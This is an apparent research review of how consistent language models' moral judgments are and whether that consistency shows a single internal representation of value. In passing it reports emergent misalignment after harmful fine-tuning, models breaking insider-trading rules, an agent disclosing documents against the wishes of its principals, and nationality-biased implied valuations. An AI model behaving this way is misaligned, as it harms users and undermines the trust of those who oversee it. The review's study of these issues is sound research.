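These findings have three possible explanations. Harmful training may change a shared representation of good and bad, it may change the model's representation of the character who is speaking, or different training data may cause similar misbehaviour through different changes inside the model.

| Test | Common representation of good and bad | Character of the speaker | Several routes |
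|---|---|---|---|
| Train on bad code with an innocent purpose | Little misbehaviour only if the purpose makes the code seem good | Little misbehaviour, because the speaker seems well-meaning | Depends on how the model represents the examples |
| Train on unpopular tastes | Misbehaviour, if the representation covers taste as well as morality | Misbehaviour, if the tastes suggest a perverse character | Misbehaviour mostly on similar prompts |
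| Remove a direction found with other training data | Misbehaviour falls | Misbehaviour falls | Misbehaviour may not fall |
| Ask whether other people's acts are wrong | Judgments get worse | Judgments can stay sound | Depends on the data |

A common representation of good and bad would explain why lessons about medicine and music can have similar effects. It less easily explains why format matters and why the large majority of answers stay harmless. The character reading explains Betley and colleagues' result with the security course more naturally, and Nadaf's experiments support it. But a reckless adviser is also worse than a cautious one, so Nadaf's directions could partly represent good and bad. Comparing speakers who differ in character without being better or worse, such as a shy one and an outgoing one, would show how much of the effect comes from character alone.

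The idea of several routes fits Li and colleagues' removal experiment best, but it is compatible with almost any result unless it specifies which data lead to which route. Measuring different kinds of misbehaviour separately should help. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) does this for training sets ranging from incorrect legal advice to insecure code. For now, the most plausible account combines the last two readings, so that models have some representation of a speaker's character before the harmful training, and different training sets affect it to different degrees, along with much else.

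The last row of the table would best distinguish bad values from a bad character. Nadaf and Li and colleagues scored how harmful the models' answers were, which measures moral performance. A model that recommends poisoning a friend's coffee might still classify the same act by a stranger as wrong, just as a novelist can write a murderer's lines while knowing that murder is wrong. If the model's judgments of strangers had changed as much as its advice, that would be much better evidence that the training had altered a representation of good and bad.

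## How consistent are the moral judgments of language models?

We could learn little from a change in a model's judgments of strangers unless those judgments were fairly stable to begin with. A model that condemned a poisoner in one version of a story and excused him in a reworded version might seem to have acquired new values when nothing inside it had changed. We would also expect moral competence to involve at least consistency, because judgments based on morally relevant considerations should stay the same when those considerations do.

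A model can be consistent in at least four ways. It is consistent across rewordings if it gives the same verdict on the same act described in different words, so it shouldn't condemn a landlord who "kept" a tenant's deposit but excuse one who "did not return" it. It is consistent across choices if its comparisons are transitive, so if it judges hitting worse than stealing, and stealing worse than lying, it should also judge hitting worse than lying. It is consistent across topics if a consideration that counts in one kind of case also counts in others. If it judges that patients are entitled to hear bad news from their doctors, it should judge that pupils are entitled to hear it from their teachers, unless the cases differ in a relevant way. Finally, its choices are consistent with its stated principles if they follow those principles. A model fails this test if it ranks honesty above loyalty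 when asked, then helps a user hide a colleague's theft.

### From choices to a scale

The best-known study of transitivity in language models covers far more than morality. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". The outcomes included a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, a devastating asteroid strike, and the gift of a kayak. They asked each question in both orders and combined the answers into a probability that the model prefers one outcome to the other.

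They then tested whether a utility function could account for these probabilities. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Since models don't always give the same answer, the researchers used a version named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in which an outcome's utility varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve. The probability of preferring x to y is then

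P(x ≻ y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Two outcomes with the same average produce a probability of 50 per cent. The probability rises towards 100 per cent as the gap between the averages grows, and large variances pull it back towards 50.

The same formula can describe judgments of wrongness. Suppose the average wrongness of hitting, stealing and lying is 2, 1 and 0 for some model, and each has a variance of 0.5, so that the square root is 1. The model's choices would then follow the middle column of this table:

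| Judgment | Consistent ranking | Cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting is worse than stealing | 84% | 84% |
| Stealing is worse than lying | 84% | 84% |
| Hitting is worse than lying | 98% | 16% |

No set of averages can produce the last column, because hitting would have to average higher than stealing, stealing higher than lying, and lying higher than hitting. With these preferences, a model has no worst act among the three.

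In the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, the probability that three outcomes formed a cycle (A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A) was below 1 per cent, compared with 25 per cent if every answer were a coin toss. Cycles became less likely as models did better on a standard test of general knowledge, and utility functions predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. The researchers conclude that value systems emerge in models as they grow. Consistent answers do not establish whether a model has one internal representation of value that produces them.

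The low rate of cycles is limited evidence of consistency, because it depends on how far apart the outcomes are. With the consistent ranking in the table, random variation alone would produce cycles about 4 per cent of the time. If the gaps between the averages were twice as large, the figure would be about 0.05 per cent, even though the judgments would be just as noisy. A model can easily rank an asteroid strike, a kayak and a fall in poverty without having a settled view on any moral question, so ranking wrongs of similar seriousness is a harder test.

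### Improving one option

A utility function can fit a fixed list of choices without predicting new ones. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) therefore tested models on better and worse versions of outcomes from the earlier study. Suppose a model prefers a world in which refugees receive warm tents to one in which scientists discover a new species. If the refugees receive solid houses instead, the model should still prefer their world. If it now prefers the discovery, but also prefers houses to tents, its preferences form a cycle.

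The researchers had a language model write six variations of each outcome, three worse than the original and three better. After checks by people and another model, they kept 100 seven-step "ladders". They compared every step with 30 other statements, asking each question 20 times, ten with the two options in each order. For each pairing of a ladder with a comparison statement, a model passed if its rate of choosing the ladder outcome never fell from one step to the next. The 16 model versions they tested passed 59.5 per cent of the time on average, with scores from 10.1 to 80.1 per cent.

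Misunderstanding the ladders doesn't fully explain these failures, because models chose the better of two steps on the same ladder about 97 per cent of the time when asked directly. They ranked houses above tents, but this ranking didn't reliably affect how they compared each with something else.

The test is very strict, though. In one of the researchers' examples, a model chooses the seven steps 10, 20, 35, 50, 48, 75 and 90 per cent of the time and fails because of the dip from 50 to 48. With 20 answers per step, a single different answer can cause a failure. Yet a model could pass by rejecting the ladder outcome at every step, or by always answering "A", which would give it a rate of 50 per cent throughout. Ajayi and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest score, had notably flat average curves. GLM-4.5 Base, a model trained only to predict text, had the lowest score,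 although its choices followed an overall trend more closely than those of almost any other model.

Larger models did not do reliably better, but most did better when they had time to reason before answering:

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest of its family) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest of its family) | 41.3% | 58.6% |
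| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

GPT-5.4 Mini outperformed the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B, a much less capable model, scored 60 per cent without reasoning, slightly more than GPT-5.4 did with it. The researchers suggest that distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's answers, may make the small model more coherent, but they did not test this. Reasoning helped every GPT-5.4 model a lot and two other models a little, but it made GLM-4.5-Hybrid worse.

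These results are compatible with the earlier finding that cycles become rarer as models grow, because a model could get better at ranking a fixed list and still respond erratically to small improvements in one item. The results also provide little evidence about moral judgment in particular, since 29 of the ladders were about American politics, 15 about personal finances and only 11 about human well-being.

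### Seven kinds of wrong

Wasson and colleagues tested transitivity using only moral wrongs. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes a model that must choose one of three military targets. It judges upsetting civilian onlookers worse than destroying an ally's tank, destroying the tank worse than destroying a temple, and destroying the temple worse than upsetting the onlookers. Whichever target it chooses, it judges that choosing another would be less wrong.

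Their experiment used one-sentence stories about seven kinds of wrong, based on moral foundations theory, but with care split into physical and emotional care. In one story, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats; in another, the US ambassador jokes in Britain about the stupidity of Americans. The researchers sorted the stories into six blocks by severity and had five models choose the worse wrong in every pair within a block. They presented each pair in both orders, which gave 60 sets of 21 choices. They switched reasoning off and read the probabilities that each model gave to "1" and "2" as its next token, instead of sampling answers.

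Each set then went through three tests. The weak test requires a single ranking that the model follows at least half the time on every pair. The strict test raises that threshold to 90 per cent. The third test allows for a model that draws on several transitive rankings.

A model can pass the weak test and still fail the third. Suppose it judges hitting worse than stealing 95 per cent of the time, stealing worse than lying 95 per cent of the time, and hitting worse than lying 80 per cent of the time. The three majority judgments fit one ranking, so the model passes the weak test. But if its answers came from a mix of rankings, each of the first two judgments would hold in 95 per cent of them, and both would hold together in at least 90 per cent. The model should then judge hitting worse than lying at least 90 per cent of the time, rather than 80.

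Of the 60 sets, 36 passed the weak test, 8 the strict test and 13 the test for several rankings. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets passing the weak test and 6 passing the strict test. Only 4 of Llama 4's sets passed the weak test.

Much of the gap between these figures and a cycle rate below 1 per cent comes from how the two studies count. Each set of seven wrongs contains 35 groups of three, and a single cycle fails the whole set. The cycles Wasson and colleagues list total 39 out of 2,100 groups, or just under 2 per cent. Random preferences among seven wrongs would be transitive only 0.24 per cent of the time, so a pass rate of 60 per cent on the weak test reflects a good deal of structure.

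The effect of order is more damaging. When the researchers swapped the two stories in every pair, the ranking or the pattern of cycles changed in 26 of 30 comparisons. In Grok's most severe block, the swap almost exactly reversed the ranking. The original, from worst to least bad, was liberty, physical care, fairness, purity, emotional care, authority, loyalty. After the swap it was loyalty, emotional care, authority, purity, fairness, physical care, liberty. The swapped set was also Grok's only one to pass the strict test.

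A model's answers can be transitive without depending on what the stories say, because the model may prefer one position. If the questions always put hitting before stealing and lying, and stealing before lying, a model that always chose the first story would appear to have a transitive ranking. Swapping the two stories in each question would reverse that ranking.

### Averages and human judgments

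When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over both orders and all six blocks, four of the five models passed the weak test and the test for several rankings. All four ranked violations of physical care worst and disloyalty least bad. The researchers call this an artefact of averaging and report that the average rankings matched none of the individual ones. But in their detailed results, GPT-5.2's average ranking is the same as its ranking in the fourth block in both orders.

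Averaging the answers to both orders of a question can reduce the effect of position. But someone who asks a chatbot for moral advice usually asks once, in one order, and gets an answer that includes the bias. The average ranking may also partly reflect the stories themselves, because human raters found the physical-care violations worse than the disloyal acts in every block.

The averages are more useful for comparing models with people. Michel Regenwetter and colleagues (2025), whose experiment Wasson and colleagues adapted, found that human moral judgments were transitive under suitable statistical models of random variation. But researchers have to estimate a person's choice probabilities from repeated answers, and Regenwetter's study also pooled answers to different stories. The language models' pooled answers were mostly transitive too, and most people shared their tendency to rank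 physical care first and loyalty last. People's moral judgments can also reverse when the order or framing of a question changes, and researchers don't yet know whether this happens more easily in models than in people.

### The same dilemma in other words

Things other than order can also change without affecting what is right. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) tested nine models as agents that had to act and not just give an opinion. In one scenario, a chemical leak is developing at an industrial site. An engineer wants the agent to intervene, but its instructions forbid this without a manager's approval. In another, the agent must decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already turned it down because of the cost. In the third, a customer asks a financial company's agent about data policies, and the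 company would prefer the agent to answer with a link.

Either choice is defensible, so the researchers did not score which one a model made. They scored four other things from its behaviour:

- Stability: its rate of acting stays the same across five paraphrases.
- Monotonicity: as the stakes rise through five levels, its rate moves in one direction or stays put.
- Decisiveness: its rate is close to 0 or 100 per cent, not 50.
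- Pareto viability: it chooses the right option once everyone affected wants the same thing and the authorities permit it.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the four, so a model that scores zero on any one of them scores zero overall. No model did well on all four in all three scenarios.

Paraphrasing had the most striking effect. Changing only the wording moved Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of acting by 99 percentage points at one level of one scenario, and eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points in at least one case. These are the worst of many combinations of scenario and level, so typical shifts were smaller. Rewording moved people's preferences by about 50 points in Tversky and Kahneman's disease experiment, but that rewording was designed to mislead, whereas these paraphrases were meant to be neutral.

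Doing well in one scenario also didn't predict doing well in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the chemical leak and 0.21 on the data policies. This is a mild kind of inconsistency across topics, because a model may have a clear policy about toxic waste and none about privacy notices.

A model can also be too consistent. On data policies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed the details almost every time, which made it perfectly decisive. But it sometimes disclosed them even after the legal team had said the documents contained errors and the customer had asked for the link instead. Libert and colleagues count this as a failure of Pareto viability. Someone with sound moral judgment would keep the same verdict when only the wording changed, but would change it after learning that the information was wrong.

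### Stated reasons and actual choices

Even a model that always makes the same choice might give reasons that don't match it. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, collected more than 600 answers from 13 models to six classic dilemmas, including one in which a man called Heinz can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug. Three other language models sorted the answers into the six stages of moral development that Lawrence Kohlberg proposed. People appeal to punishment and self-interest at the first two stages, to social expectations and rules at the next two, and to abstract principles such as human rights at the last two.

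The models' reasons were unusually uniform. The judges put 86 per cent of answers at stages 5 and 6, and the average stage ranged only from 5.28 for a dilemma about stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem. Asking the models to reason step by step, or to answer as a moral philosopher, did not significantly change the stage. About half of human adults are at stage 4, according to Kasat and colleagues, and people tend to move between stages from one dilemma to another.

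The researchers conclude that models have learned to sound morally mature without reasoning about the particular problem, and they call this moral ventriloquism. Scoring at the same stage on different dilemmas is only weak evidence for it. The same respect for life could lead someone to approve of Heinz's theft and condemn Frank's push, and both answers would be at the same stage. The comparison with humans is also rough, because the percentages are approximate and one source cited for them, the Moral Machine experiment, recorded people's choices but not their reasons. The researchers acknowledge that developers may train models to produce the kind of language that scores at Kohlberg's highest stages.

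The mismatch between reasons and choices bears more directly on competence. Some models gave stage 5 or 6 reasons for choices that seemed to belong at stage 3 or 4, as if someone praised the value of life and then told Heinz to obey the law. The gap was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in two large models trained for reasoning. But across all the models, reasons and choices were strongly associated (Cramér's V of 0.61, where 1 is a perfect association). Kohlberg also classified people by their reasons, not their choices, and people at the same stage can disagree about what Heinz should do. Calling a choice "low-stage" therefore requires an extra judgment, which language models made and human raters didn't check.

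Mazeika and colleagues describe a gap between models' choices and their stated values that doesn't depend on Kohlberg. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny valuing one country's people more than another's when asked directly. The exchange rate comes from curves fitted to many choices, so it may not match the answer to any single question. The researchers also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. A little over 60 per cent of the time, the largest models named the option with the highest utility as measured from their forced choices, which makes those choices a useful but unreliable guide to what the models say in their own words.

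### Differences between models and between methods

The studies disagree about how consistent models are partly because they ask for different things:

| Study | What the models did | Versions of each question | What counted as inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | chose between very varied outcomes | both orders, combined | a cycle among three outcomes |
| Ajayi and colleagues | compared seven versions of an outcome with a fixed alternative | both orders, combined | any fall as the outcome improved |
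| Wasson and colleagues | chose the worse of two wrongs | both orders, tested separately | any cycle among seven wrongs |
| Libert and colleagues | acted or held back | five paraphrases | changes with wording, reversals, near coin-tosses, ignoring a clear answer |
| Kasat and colleagues | answered dilemmas freely | three styles of prompt | reasons at a higher stage than the choice |

The choice of method most clearly affects the results on monotonicity. Ajayi and colleagues found frequent failures, while Libert and colleagues reported scores of at least 0.9 in 22 of 27 combinations of model and scenario. Libert and colleagues divided the net change in a model's rate by its total movement up and down, and corrected for chance. The example that fell from 50 to 48 per cent has a net change of 80 points and a total movement of 84, so it fails Ajayi and colleagues' test completely but scores at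 least 0.95 on Libert and colleagues' measure. The two groups could therefore have reached opposite results even if their models were equally consistent.

Results also depend on settings such as temperature, which controls how much randomness the software adds when it picks each token. In a separate scenario about insider trading, Libert and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5.3 per cent of runs at a temperature of 0 and 53.3 per cent at 0.6. GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet refused at every temperature. Because the effect of temperature depends on the model, testing at a single temperature can make two models look more alike than they are. The effect of reasoning also varies by model, so the transitivity results for models that answered without reasoning may underestimate how well those models do when they can reason first.

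Differences within one study are better evidence about the models themselves, because every model got the same questions. GPT-5.2 was clearly more transitive than Llama 4 on the same stories. GPT-5.4 had the lowest average score of the nine agents and also did poorly on the ladders without reasoning, and this agreement between two different methods suggests a real weakness. But the models' ranking differed greatly between the three agent scenarios, which are too few to show which model is most consistent in general.

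None of the five studies gave people the same questions as the models under the same conditions. Researchers could compare them more fairly by giving both moral cases of similar seriousness, each in several paraphrases and both orders, and asking for a choice, a reason and the principle behind it. They could then measure all four kinds of consistency on the same cases, and check whether a model that changes its verdict with the wording also changes its stated principle.

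## When do consistent moral answers show a single internal representation of value?

Suppose a future model passed every one of these tests. It gave the same verdict in any wording and either order, ranked a hundred wrongs without a cycle, and followed its own stated principles. Many people would conclude that it had values, and that all its verdicts came from one representation of good and bad somewhere inside it. Their argument would run as follows:

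1. The model's moral answers are consistent, meaning that they fit a single scale from better to worse.
2. If a model's answers fit a single scale, one internal representation of value produces them.
3. Therefore, one internal representation of value produces this model's answers.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but current models satisfy the first premise only partly, and the second is false even for a perfectly consistent model. Consider a program that ranks wrongs by the number of letters in their names, so that stealing (8) is worse than hitting (7), and hitting is worse than lying (5). Its answers never form a cycle, yet nothing inside it represents value. As Wasson and colleagues point out, a process with no moral content can produce choices that fit a ranking.

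The second premise is easy to confuse with its converse, that a system with one representation of value will give consistent answers. The converse is more plausible, but it has exceptions too. Suppose a model represents the wrongness of hitting as 2.0, stealing as 1.9 and lying as 1.8, but adds 0.15 to whichever act comes first in the question. Asked which is worse, stealing or hitting, it picks stealing (2.05 against 2.0). Asked about lying or stealing, it picks lying (1.95 against 1.9). Asked about hitting or lying, it picks hitting (2.15 against 1.8). Its answers form a cycle even though it represents all three acts on one scale.

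Wasson and colleagues hold that nobody should credit a model with weighing moral values if no ranking fits its choices. That rule is sensible for deciding whether to rely on the choices, but too strict for judging what is inside the model. A model could contain a consistent ranking of values while a bias, such as one towards the story presented first, keeps its choices from fitting that ranking. This is a real possibility, since Wasson and colleagues found that the order of the stories strongly affects the answers.

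### What a utility function describes

Economists and philosophers have long argued about a similar inference, from people's choices to their desires. They start from representation theorems, which prove that if choices meet certain conditions, someone can describe them as maximising a utility function. For a finite list of wrongs, two conditions are enough: the chooser can compare any two of them, and the comparisons are transitive. There is then a function u such that

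x is at least as wrong as y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y)

Any consistent ranking of a list of acts by wrongness can be expressed in numbers. Each act's score is the number of acts on the list, including itself, that it is at least as wrong as. If hitting is worse than stealing and stealing is worse than lying, the scores are 3, 2 and 1. An observer can work out these scores from the answers alone, so they contain no further information about what produced the answers. The numbers 300, 7 and −2 would describe the same ranking equally well.

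Theorems about risky choices, such as Leonard Savage's, show that someone whose preferences meet stricter conditions chooses as if she gave each outcome a probability and a utility, multiplied the two, added up the results and took the option with the highest total. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* point out that these probabilities and utilities need not be her actual beliefs and desires, and that a different formula might fit the same preferences and match her psychology better. For example, multiplying every probability by ten makes every total ten times as large but leaves the order of the options unchanged.

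There are two main ways to read such theorems, which Elliott (2026), in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, calls constructivism and realism and defines for probabilities. Constructivists take preferences as fundamental and treat the numbers as a device for representing patterns in them. Realists think the numbers represent a real psychological quantity that helps cause the preferences. The encyclopedia article *Decision Theory* takes the constructivist view of rational people, who "merely act as if they maximize subjective expected utility".

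Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend the realist side. They compare preferences and beliefs to electrons, which scientists accept as real although nobody can observe them directly. Okasha (2016), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, thinks the choice depends on the purpose. He prefers the realist reading for describing how people decide, but argues that the other reading is indispensable for saying how they ought to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia also suggests that the realist reading may best explain why someone's preferences fit the theory.

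Physicists believe in electrons because the same particles explain many different observations, from chemical bonds to lightning. A realist about utility functions needs similar support, and a utility function that explains only the choices from which it was calculated doesn't have it. The claim that a model has a unified value representation is realist because it means that the model's moral outputs causally depend on something inside it. If the utility function is only a description, the model contains no such representation for researchers to remove or patch.

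### Three systems with the same answers

Three hypothetical systems have to choose the worse act in each of the 15 possible pairs of six wrongs: breaking someone's leg, breaking someone's arm, stealing a laptop, stealing a bicycle, lying to sell a broken lamp, and lying to get a child's bus fare.

The first system is a lookup table with 15 stored answers. The second has separate rules for each topic. It compares injuries by how long they take to heal, thefts by the price of the stolen object and lies by the amount of money involved. A further rule ranks any injury as worse than any theft and any theft as worse than any lie. The third uses one shared evaluation for all topics. It estimates how badly each act sets back the victim and chooses the act with the higher estimate as the worse one.

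All three rank the six acts in the order given above. They would get identical, perfect scores on any test of transitivity that used only these pairs, and the same utility function would describe them all. New cases and changes to their internal workings tell them apart:

| Test | Lookup table | Separate rules | Shared evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "fracturing" instead of "breaking" an arm | No answer | Same answers | Same answers |
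| Pinching someone, or emptying a pensioner's savings account | No answer | Pinching is worse | Emptying the account is worse |
| Reading someone's diary, or stealing a bicycle | No answer | No answer | Gives an answer |
| Raise the number the system uses for the bicycle as far as possible | No number to raise | Stealing it becomes worse than stealing the laptop (1 answer changes) | Stealing it becomes the worst act of all (3 answers change) |
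| Reverse the most influential component | 1 answer changes | 12 answers change | All 15 change |

A language model would always produce some answer, so gaps like those in the first column would probably appear as guesses or answers borrowed from similar cases. It might also combine all three designs, using memorised verdicts for famous dilemmas and more general methods for the rest.

The last row shows how an intervention can mislead. The most influential component of the second system is the rule that ranks the topics. Reversing this rule changes 80 per cent of the answers, so a researcher might conclude that she had found a single representation of value unless she noticed that the three comparisons within a topic had not changed. Raising the number for the bicycle is a better test because it checks whether the quantity that ranks one theft above another also ranks thefts against injuries.

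*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that learned only to predict legal moves in Othello. It developed an internal representation of the board, and changing that representation affected what the network did. The legal moves alone would not have shown that the network used such a representation, because another method could have produced them. A similar test for morality would change how a model represents the wrongness of one theft and check whether its comparisons of that theft with cruelty, disloyalty and lying all shift as they would on a single scale. When Liga and colleagues removed ten attention heads, many kinds of judgment changed, but this could also happen if the heads carried the results of several separate evaluations.

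### How much the evidence is worth

Consistency is still some evidence for a shared representation, and Bayes' rule shows how much. In terms of odds, the rule is

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if there is a shared representation) ÷ P(evidence if there isn't)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose the odds start even, and a model would pass a consistency test with probability 0.9 if it had a shared representation and 0.6 if it didn't. The first probability is below 1 because something like the bias towards the first option could still make the model fail. The second is fairly high because texts almost always treat murder as worse than lying, so even separate rules learned from text would tend to agree on easy cases.

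| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of a shared representation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| The model's answers are consistent | 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| It then passes an independent causal test | 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8 | 12 to 1 | 92% |
| It fails the causal test instead | 0.2 ÷ 0.9 = 0.22 | 1 to 3 | 25% |

The causal test is stronger evidence mainly because a model without a shared representation would rarely pass it. Consistent answers are likewise good evidence when such a model would be unlikely to give them. On a test full of comparisons like the pinch and the savings account, where separate rules tend to go wrong, a model with a shared representation might have a 0.7 probability of passing and a model without one 0.2. Passing would then multiply the odds of a shared representation by 3.5, even though a model with one would pass this test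 less often than the easy test.

Repeating the easy test adds much less evidence than it seems to, because the results are not independent. A model that passes one set of easy pairs by using separate rules will probably pass the next four sets the same way. Five independent results, each with a ratio of 1.5, would multiply the odds by 7.6, almost as much as the causal test.

### The best case for the inference

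The first argument for inferring a single representation of value from consistent answers is that it takes less storage. A system that stored every pairwise comparison among a thousand wrongs would need 499,500 entries. One with a single scale would need only a thousand numbers, or fewer if it could calculate them from features such as harm and intention. Hauser and colleagues argue that nobody could memorise a verdict for every possible act, and the same applies to models.

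This is a strong argument against a pure lookup table but a weak one against separate rules. Seven topics need only seven rules for comparisons within a topic and 21 for comparisons between topics, which a network with billions of parameters could easily store. The most compact design may also not be specifically moral, since a model could be even more compact if it evaluated thefts, bad manners and lost raffles in the same way.

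Success with new cases is better evidence, because it can't come from memorised answers. MINT Lab's review *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a 2024 study in which Fränken and colleagues used software to generate new dilemmas. Like people, GPT-4 and Claude 2 both rated harm as less permissible when it was a means to an end than when it was a side effect.

According to the same review, Kilov and colleagues (2025) found that language models generally outperformed non-expert humans on stories from existing tests, but several did significantly worse than people on new stories that buried the morally relevant facts among irrelevant ones. Models released since then may do better. But Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers and found that the vast majority used prepared scenarios that highlight the morally relevant facts, so most published successes come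 from the easier kind of test.

The third argument is practical. When we predict what something will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, we take what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance. It is easier to predict a chess program's next move by saying that it "wants" to protect its queen than by tracing its calculations, and as Freire and colleagues explain, this doesn't commit anyone to a view about what the program is really like. Similarly, a company that uses a model to sort complaints may only need to know that the model's next thousand verdicts will resemble its last thousand. An as-if utility function may be good enough for that, without anyone having to inspect the model.

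These predictions are least reliable for unfamiliar cases. The utility function that fits all three systems on the original 15 pairs doesn't predict what any of them will do about the pinch and the savings account, so a company that expects unusual complaints would have a practical reason to find out which kind of system it has.

### The facsimile problem

A similar doubt applies to moral competence itself. In 2026 Haas and colleagues, a group that included Google DeepMind researchers, published a plan in *Nature* for testing whether language models have it. The plan centres on the facsimile problem. According to *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026), the problem is that nothing in a language model's design guarantees that the process behind a moral answer has the structure of the reasoning the answer appears to reflect. The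 model may have seen the test questions, the accepted answers and years of commentary on both.

Whether a system is morally competent is a separate question from whether it has a single representation of value. A lookup table only imitates moral competence, however consistent its answers are. Separate rules that respond to injury, loss and deception could amount to moral competence without a single representation of value. A program that counts letters has a single scale but no moral competence. Even if a researcher proved that a model used one scale for everything, they would still have to show that the scale represented moral value rather than, for example, how upsetting the words were.

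Haas and colleagues describe two further problems. The first is moral multidimensionality, where many considerations can affect a verdict and their importance depends on the context. An article about the paper in UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of co-author Joshua May's university, gives examples. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if the lie is part of a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model has to tell morally relevant differences from irrelevant ones.

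The other problem is pluralism. According to UAB Reporter, people's moral norms vary between cultures and areas of life, so researchers may need different tests for different places. Freire and colleagues describe a problem with models, which can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives without having a stable one of their own. Both kinds of pluralism make consistency harder to use as evidence. Wasson and colleagues report that Haas's group thinks a model with many users should accommodate several sets of moral commitments. Such a model might properly give different answers to a Jesuit and a utilitarian, so researchers would have to keep the moral outlook fixed while testing for consistency.

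The plan calls for adversarial tests, made up of new questions that a facsimile should get wrong because the obvious answer is a mistake. One of the group's examples is a case of artificial insemination with very tangled family relationships, which a model that relied on surface resemblance might condemn as incest. Researchers should also repeat each question in different formats, because some models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple choice or open-ended.

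Finally, researchers should vary both relevant and irrelevant details in each story, so that the test can support a claim of competence as well as undermine it. A model that calls every lie wrong will pass when only the day of the week changes, but it will fail when the lie is for a surprise party. Correct responses to both kinds of change, across hundreds of unfamiliar stories, would be difficult for a facsimile of moral competence to produce. Current models do not always ignore irrelevant details. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites a study in which incidental emotional details shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases.

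Henselmans and colleagues ran another kind of adversarial test, in which nine models had to defend their verdicts on 200 ambiguous dilemmas. A judge model classified each argument by type and generated the critical questions that apply to that type. For an argument from an established rule, for instance, one question could be whether the case was an exception. Two judge models then scored the replies on whether their claims were believable, relevant and sufficient. Every model scored well above the minimum on all three measures. But each model switched to a different type of argument between its earlier reasoning and its final justification in at least 20 per cent of dilemmas.

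The good defences are weak evidence against a facsimile, because a model that can imitate moral argument can probably also imitate replies to standard objections. The changes of argument show that we can't assume a model's stated reason is the one it used, but they don't prove a facsimile, since someone can have two good reasons for the same verdict. Henselmans and colleagues think that research on models' internal workings can't yet confirm that a verdict rests on moral considerations, so they test the arguments instead.

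### Agreement between models

Several models that give the same consistent answers are not necessarily independent evidence. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers, GPT-5.2 and Gemini ranked all seven kinds of wrong in the same order. DeepSeek's ranking differed from theirs by one swap of adjacent items, and Grok's by two. There are 5,040 possible orders, so agreement this close is very unlikely to be due to chance.

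But these models learned from overlapping text and judged the same stories, some of which people also find worse than others, so they are no more independent than societies that took a rule from the same missionaries. If each of the four models' consistency were independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, together they would multiply the odds of a shared representation by about 5. But the last three would add almost nothing to the first if the training text made all four consistent in the same way.

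However, models trained on overlapping text don't always agree. MINT Lab's review describes a study of seven models' verdicts on more than 10,000 personal conflicts from Reddit. Llama 2 blamed the narrator in 79 per cent of cases, while Claude Haiku cleared them in 87 per cent. Agreement between models ranged from −0.64 to 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Yet some models were quite consistent with themselves, and GPT-4's self-agreement was 0.85. The training that models receive after first learning from text probably explains some of these differences.

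Agreement between models would be better evidence if the models had less in common. Researchers could train small models on separate collections of text, some with few explicit moral judgments, and see whether the models still ranked unfamiliar wrongs the same way. They would still need to examine the models' internal workings to find out whether similar answers came from similar mechanisms.

### The same standard for people

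We conclude that our friends have moral values without inspecting their brains, so it may seem unfair to demand a causal test from a language model. Zhu and Lazar argue that researchers have judged models more harshly than people. They re-examined MoReBench, a test in which judges mark free-form answers to dilemmas against philosophers' lists of the points a good analysis should contain. Three leading models had earned only 68 to 72 per cent.

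Zhu and Lazar instead gave the three models the philosophers' task of writing the rubrics. The models' rubrics covered 84 to 89 per cent of the content of the human ones. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44 per cent of the human rubrics broke the test's requirement that their points be general. When they rewrote the rubrics to meet this requirement, the models' original answers scored 18.4 points higher on average.

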